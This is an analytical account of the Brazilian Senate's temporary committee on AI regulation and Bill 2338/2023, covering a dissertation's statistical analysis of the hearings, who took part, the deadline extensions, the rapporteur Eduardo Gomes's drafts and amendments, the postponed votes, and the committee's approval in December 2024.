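Ana Luíza Gomes analysed the transcripts of all fourteen hearings, about 1.45 million characters, to find out how the debate was structured and who took part. She used IRaMuTeQ, a program for statistical text analysis. It cuts a text into segments of about 40 words, records which words occur in each, and groups segments with similar vocabulary. A researcher then interprets and names the groups.

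She found five categories. Governance and risk, with words such as "systems", "risk" and "transparency", made up 33.1% of the text. Global context and innovation, with words such as "technology", "companies" and "startups", made up 35.5%. The other three were courtesies (22.5%), colloquial speech (6.6%) and formal openings (2.3%). She concluded that the committee had alternated between protection and innovation to bring both camps into the process and build a compromise.

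Her main statistical evidence is a correlation of -0.743 between the shares of the two large themes, governance and innovation, across the hearings. When one took up more of a hearing, the other usually took up less. The correlation follows from the shares she reports for each hearing, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It weakens to about -0.65 without the first hearing, which had 61% governance and 4.9% innovation. Shares that must add up to 100% also tend to correlate negatively, because more of one leaves less for the others. If each hearing's segments were drawn at random from the same overall mix, the expected correlation between these two themes would be about -0.52. With only fourteen hearings, chance could explain the difference between -0.52 and -0.743.

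The number of segments also doesn't match the amount of text. The percentages for the individual hearings fit a total of 619 segments, but 1.45 million characters should give roughly 6,000 segments of 40 words. Either the segments were much longer than she describes, or the program classified only about a tenth of the material.

The near-equal shares fit a debate in which both themes mattered, but they do not show that the committee planned the balance. A simpler explanation for the differences between hearings is that each had its own subject and guests. Her quotations do not help the argument either. She illustrates the protection camp with Borges de Carvalho's remark about balance and the innovation camp with his announcement of an ANPD proposal.

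Some of her factual claims are wrong. She calls Pontes the committee's chair, but he was vice-chair, as Senado Federal's *Pauta 11ª Reunião* (2023) confirms. The transcripts may have caused the mistake, since they label whoever is presiding as "president". She also says that concerns raised by experts and civil society at the hearings led senators to propose new bills, including Bill 3592/2023 on images and voices of dead people. That bill was already before the Senate on 16 August 2023, two months before the committee's first hearing. Bill 266/2024 came after the first round, so the hearings could have prompted it, but she offers no evidence that they did.

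### Who was heard

The dissertation's strongest part is its count of the 104 speakers, of whom only 28 (26.9%) were women. Only five speakers (4.8%) came from groups she considers outside the technical, political and business elite: the Indigenous speaker Time'i Awaete-Assurini, the Black activist Nina da Hora, Coninck of the CUT, and the musicians Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. She argues that a law made this way lacks sufficient democratic legitimacy, but she does not claim that anyone deliberately excluded these groups.

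The 4.8% depends heavily on her definition, which includes two famous musicians but leaves out most of the speakers from civil-society organisations, who made up 16.3% in one of her classifications. Some of those organisations argued for the people she considers absent. Guedes, for example, spoke about discrimination against Black people and residents of poor neighbourhoods. Still, the hearings had very few speakers who could describe being wrongly arrested or losing a job because of an AI system, and an organisation's researcher is no substitute for them.

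The committee's leaders saw the process as unusually open. Viana opened the hearing of 2 July by saying that the committee was "open to all proposals, suggestions" and contributions from Brazilians. Gomes thanked Viana and Pontes for their effort to listen to everyone, and said that the committee would go down in history for revising its text at each stage. Several speakers, including critics of the text, praised Gomes's willingness to talk.

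The committee was open to organised groups, but ordinary citizens had much less access. Viewers could send questions online or by telephone, and at the end of that hearing Viana read out the first names of seven people who had done so. He apologised that there was no time to answer them because the plenary session was about to begin.

Written contributions had raised a similar problem. ITS Rio's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024), a public appeal by a technology policy institute, objected that the rapporteur's office had allowed only two weeks for comments, from 24 April to 8 May. The office received more than 2,000 pages but had not published them by 17 May, so outsiders could not check whose suggestions Gomes had adopted. In August, Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*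 (2024) also criticised the committee as unrepresentative and opaque.

The range of speakers widened over time. Ana Luíza Gomes found an average of two categories of participant, such as government or universities, at each of the first five hearings, and 3.25 at each of the four in 2024. But Eduardo Gomes had written his report by then, so the more varied hearings had less chance of changing the bill's basic design.

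## The deadline extensions, the rapporteur's drafts and the committee's vote

The committee voted on 5 December 2024, 478 days after the Senate created it. Its original term was 120 days, which the plenary extended five times. Gomes presented a preliminary text in April 2024 and a formal report in June, then revised the report in July, November and December. Viana called off votes on 9 July and 3 December because senators still disagreed, and Gomes kept making concessions until the week of the vote.

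### Five extensions

The extensions appear in Senado Federal's record of Request 722/2023.

| Request | Approved | Length | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1102/2023 | 12 December 2023 | 120 days | First round of hearings over, no draft yet |
| 329/2024 | 14 May 2024 | 55 days | Comments on the preliminary text had just closed |
| 534/2024 | 17 July 2024 | 60 days | Eight days after the first cancelled vote |
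| 645/2024 | 11 September 2024 | 60 days | One week after the last hearing |
| 754/2024 | 13 November 2024 | Not stated | Two weeks before Gomes read his November revision |

Viana signed the first two extension requests, Pacheco the one in July and Pontes the one in November. The first extension ran until about 22 May 2024, because the Senate's rules don't count congressional recesses toward a temporary committee's deadline. Without that rule, it would have expired on 11 April, before Gomes had published any text. The committee's leaders disagreed about the deadline. On 18 June, Viana said the committee would close in August, while Pontes thought the limit was 17 July, which was about right.

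The record lists the extension requests without giving reasons, but senators gave some at the meetings. The first extension is easily explained, since the work plan had never fitted into 120 days. In June, Pontes argued that the committee needed more time because the 2023 hearings had discussed Pacheco's original bill and Gomes's text was now substantially different. In July, Viana said that he and Gomes had agreed from the start not to hurry.

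### The preliminary text of April 2024

Gomes presented his first text on 24 April 2024. He called it a provisional view of the contributions so far, published early so that people could criticise it. It was not a formal report and did not recommend a vote on any of the bills. Senators, companies and the public could send suggestions until 8 May, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). By July he had received almost 2,500 pages.

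He described the text as a synthesis of Pacheco's bill and Bill 21/2020 from the Chamber, drawing also on the British approach, President Biden's executive order on AI and the European rules. In Senado Federal's transcript, he names the people behind several of the changes:

- **Supervision.** Each existing agency would regulate AI in its own field, such as the central bank in finance, within a national system that one authority would coordinate. Gomes thanked health, finance, retail and technology associations for persuading him.
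- **Promotion of AI.** A new chapter called for public investment in research and education. He credited the national confederation of industry (CNI) and the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede.
- **Copyright.** He said that earlier proposals had been "very timid" in protecting artists and journalists, and thanked the Ministry of Culture.

Gomes gave this list while thanking people in public, so it is better evidence of whom he wanted to credit than of who wrote what. It also shows that he was negotiating with opposing interests at the same time. The CNI later became one of the bill's main critics, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede became one of its defenders.

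The text left the executive to name the coordinating authority. Gomes said he looked favourably on the government's request to name the ANPD, provided that it was restructured and strengthened. He had made much the same suggestion in September 2023.

Gomes was more specific about harms than he had been at the committee's first meeting. The text had a new chapter on generative AI, with duties meant to prevent false news, hatred and violence. He said that children were increasingly "addicted and intoxicated" by these systems, which he called a public health problem. "We can take risks, but we cannot tolerate injustices," he said. He also said that protecting citizens' rights was urgent but regulating AI was not, a distinction that is hard to maintain because the bill was his means of protecting those rights.

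Alexandre Padilha, President Lula's minister for relations with Congress, attended and promised a single contribution from the whole government. Three deputies also came, including Eduardo Bismarck, the author of Bill 21/2020, and Luisa Canziani, its rapporteur in the Chamber. Gomes wanted them involved early so that the two houses could agree on a text. He and Padilha hoped to finish during 2024, while Brazil chaired the G20.

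### The report of June 2024

The committee was due to meet on 12 June, but the meeting was cancelled that morning (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2024). Gomes read the report on 18 June instead. The committee received 49 amendments at 13:01 that day, two hours before the meeting (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2024).

Senators argued about the amendments before Gomes could begin reading his report. Viana complained that groups that had already spoken at the hearings and submitted 40 amendments were now submitting 40 or 50 more. Laércio Oliveira, who had filed almost 30 himself, defended amendments as a way of giving the rapporteur good ideas. He wanted new hearings before the reading, while Pontes wanted them afterwards so that people could discuss the new text. Fabiano Contarato of the Workers' Party replied that the committee had already held ten hearings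 with more than 80 guests, and that no text would ever satisfy everyone. The senators compromised by agreeing that Gomes would read the report that day and the committee would hold more hearings before voting.

Gomes accepted late contributions from people who had missed the earlier debate, but found it strange that regular participants had suddenly asked for more time. He compared the process to a hurdles race in which all the hurdles appear in the last ten metres. He insisted that companies and associations put their names to their proposals, and that those who wanted no regulation admit it. He said that, because of the last-minute bargaining, the text he was about to read contained things he disagreed with.

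The report kept the structure of Pacheco's bill but replaced its wording with a substitute text. Many of the changes can be traced to specific amendments, because the Senate transcript gives Gomes's decision on each one. Amendment 4 led to a requirement for identifying marks on all synthetic content. Amendment 8 extended the bans on excessive-risk systems to cover development as well as use. Gomes took most of the definitions and principles, and the idea of a chapter on promoting AI, from Amendment 1, Pontes's complete alternative to the bill.

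The origin of other changes is less clear. The report named the ANPD as coordinator, which the government had requested, but Gomes did not say what had decided the choice. It also added a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with no source given for the idea, and a section on general-purpose AI, a subject missing from the 2023 work plan. Gomes said only that this section would bring Brazil closer to the international context.

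Gomes rejected many amendments without giving a reason, but the reasons he did give were sometimes good. One amendment would have removed the authority's power to change the list of high-risk systems, and he answered that new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate. Another would have used computing power to decide which systems the law covered, and he objected that a law tied to a technical figure becomes obsolete. The EU's AI Act uses such a figure to identify the general-purpose models likely to pose the greatest risks, but lets the European Commission change the figure.

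Gomes was less convincing on biometric identification. He largely accepted Amendment 3, a proposal to shorten the list of such systems counted as high-risk, arguing that their widespread use had shown that, as a rule, they could not cause significant harm. That may be true of unlocking a phone, but it does not address the evidence Mendes gave the committee in October 2023 on arrests after police facial recognition, where even a rare error can put someone in prison.

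The report also seems to contradict itself on credit scoring. In answering Amendment 3, Gomes said that systems assessing people's ability to take on debt undeniably affected them and must stay on the high-risk list. He then rejected Amendment 48, which would have included those systems. Two weeks later Paula Guedes was still asking for them to be put back on the list. The contradiction may be one of the formal errors Gomes had warned his report would contain.

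### The vote that Viana called off in July

On 4 July, Gomes read a revision, and Viana scheduled the vote for 9 July. Opposition senators feared that the bill would restrict speech on social media. Gomes replied that it was neither the fake-news bill, which the Chamber had yet to debate, nor the electoral code. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he called the existing situation "the worst regulation there is", in which a few people give orders to everyone and nobody has any obligations.

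Five days later, Viana refused to hold the vote until the committee had clarified every point. He said most of the disputed points had already been debated, and accused some critics of exploiting public ignorance to gain attention and money on social media. But he also argued that a very controversial bill would not pass the plenary or the Chamber. According to Congresso em Foco, he wanted to hold the vote after the municipal elections in October. Viana was preparing to run for mayor of Belo Horizonte, though he did not give this as a reason.

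Senado Federal's transcript of the meeting records several objections from the opposition. Izalci Lucas, by then in the Liberal Party, brought a CNI document and argued that article 1 regulated the technology itself rather than its uses. He feared that young programmers would do the same work from other countries. He also suspected that the hurry came from the Supreme Court and its interest in elections. Marcos Rogério, another Liberal Party senator, said he had checked the text line by line and found that AI was only a small part of it. His main worry was how the text would deal with disinformation.

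Pontes thought that fear had shaped the text. He opposed writing the list of high-risk systems into the law, because the list would soon be out of date, and wanted to leave copyright and false news to the laws on those subjects. That was sensible for copyright, which already had a law, but the fake-news bill was still waiting in the Chamber, so false news would have remained unregulated for the time being. Pontes also warned against discussing the AI bill in an "infinite loop".

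Some senators supported the text or wanted to strengthen it. Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party called its provisions on the integrity of information a great achievement and supported sharing supervision between the ANPD and other agencies. Contarato wanted more protection for workers. Gomes joked that Contarato was trying to hold a constituent assembly inside the AI report, but agreed that AI would eventually force Brazil to rethink employment.

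The left-wing news site Brasil de Fato blamed the failure on lobbying by technology companies and the CNI and on resistance from the right and far right. The transcript gives some support to the claim about lobbying. Lucas openly relied on the CNI's document, and both Viana and Gomes complained of an organisation that had won nine of its ten points and then attacked the whole bill over the tenth. But that lobbying does not explain everything, since several senators objected to the provisions on disinformation for their own political reasons, and artists, unions and digital rights groups were also pressing for changes.

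Gomes accepted the delay calmly, saying that nobody there was in a hurry to make mistakes. He said that first the opposition and later the government had the votes to force the text through, but he wanted an agreement. He argued that an early vote would have gained little because the bill would have sat through the July recess and then perhaps in the Chamber of Deputies, where other Senate bills were already stalled. He saw no use in sending more bills without a minimum of agreement between the two houses.

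At the same meeting, he agreed with Pacheco's remark that AI was no more dangerous than human stupidity, because people supply what AI learns from. This view treats people, rather than the systems, as the danger. It fits fraud and disinformation well, but not the problem of systems whose creators do not fully understand how they work, which Viana had raised in August 2023.

### The November revision and the last concessions

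Gomes read his next revision on 28 November, almost five months after the date first planned for the vote. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) shows that staff added it to the agenda at 09:57, three minutes before the meeting was due to start. According to Brasil de Fato, Gomes said the new text balanced the preservation of fundamental rights with the conditions for technological development.

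Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) largely agreed. The organisation, whose founder Bruno Bioni had been one of the jurists, supported the text because it kept the risk-based approach and sought a balance between innovation and rights. But it said the text had weakened workers' rights and the protection against automation that the Constitution promises them. It also called the pressure from powerful parts of industry extremely worrying. The weaker protections for workers were a notable retreat, since Gomes had promised the trade union confederation CUT more conversations about work in July. Industry pressure is a plausible cause, but the statement does not directly link it to the changes.

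The committee was due to vote on 3 December. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* reported that the bill was already on the plenary's agenda for 5 December. On 3 December Gomes filed another revision, which staff added to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) at 12:40 for a meeting timed at 12:47. Members of both the opposition and the government's side objected to two points in the report. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* says Gomes gave the two sides 48 hours to state their positions and the vote moved to 5 December.

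The amendments show how much he gave away in the final week. These are his recommendations in June and November and the result the committee approved in December:

| Date | Amendments accepted in full | Accepted in part |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 16 | 13 |
| 28 November | 26 | 29 |
| 5 December | 27 | 58 |

The record lists Amendment 183 in both columns for December. Some of the increase comes from amendments numbered above 146, the highest number in the November list. But a week before 5 December, Gomes had recommended rejecting sixteen of the amendments that were accepted at least in part on that date. One of these, Amendment 14, extended the duties for general-purpose systems to generative AI, so not every late change weakened the bill. The figures also don't measure how important each amendment was.

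The most important change concerned online platforms. The approved text no longer classified systems that recommend and distribute content on a large scale as high-risk, as the June text had. High-risk status brought duties such as algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company examines a system's likely effects on people's rights. The change addressed the opposition's complaint that an AI bill was being used to regulate social media. It was very probably a condition of the opposition's agreement, though this is an inference.

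Gomes had good reason to make the concession if the bill would otherwise have failed, and it brought the text closer to his July statement that AI regulation should not be mixed with elections or freedom of expression. But he gave up something he had argued for in June, when he singled out recommendation systems on large platforms because they could bias political debate and enclose people in groups that repeat the same ideas. Nothing in the later debate showed that this danger was smaller than he had thought.

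### The votes and the bill's present state

The committee approved the report on 5 December by symbolic vote, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024). A symbolic vote does not record each senator's position, so it cannot show how many members were still unhappy with the text. The committee recommended passing Pacheco's bill in the form of Gomes's substitute text and declaring the other seven bills moot. It also asked the plenary to treat the matter as urgent.

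The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. On 17 December, the Senate's presidency declared the committee's work complete and closed its file, 490 days after the request that created the committee.

The Chamber has taken longer than the committee did. In July 2026, a news report said the vote had been put off until after that year's elections. In October 2026, the bill was still before the deputies, with 37 other proposals attached.
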